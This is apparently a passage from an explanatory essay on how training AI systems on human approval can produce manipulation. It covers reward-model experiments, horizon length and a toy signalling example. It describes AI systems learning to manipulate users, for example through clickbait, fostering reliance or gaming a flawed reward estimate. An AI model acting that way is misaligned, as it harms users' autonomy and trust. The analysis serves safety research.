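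There may be little time to stop training before harm appears. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Sharma and colleagues found no such effect from a weaker kind of optimisation. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out answers that reduce autonomy, had a model write 32 answers to each, and picked the best using a preference model, which predicts what people will like. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer reduced autonomy. But the preference model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the result doesn't show that light optimisation of raw approval would be safe.

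Another option is to shorten the period over which K seeks rewards. This rules out slow forms of manipulation and makes investments like reliance less rewarding, but it can also hide the harms of manipulation that works quickly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's engagement now and lowers their trust later. A system that looks one step ahead chooses the clickbait, which it would avoid if it looked further ahead.

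The designer could also restrict K to a few policies. Suppose K must always signal "Left", always signal "Right" or always stay silent, and that these change J's payoff by +4, −4 and 0. An estimate of +1, −9 and 0 gets the sizes badly wrong but the order right, so K can't raise the estimate by switching to a policy that makes J worse off. This no longer holds if K can mix the signals. Sending "Left" 60% of the time and "Right" 40% gains J 0.8 on average, but the estimate is −3, so training would move K from this mixture to silence and leave J worse off. A short menu is easier to check, but it would prevent K from discovering useful actions the designer had left out, such as cleaning the river.
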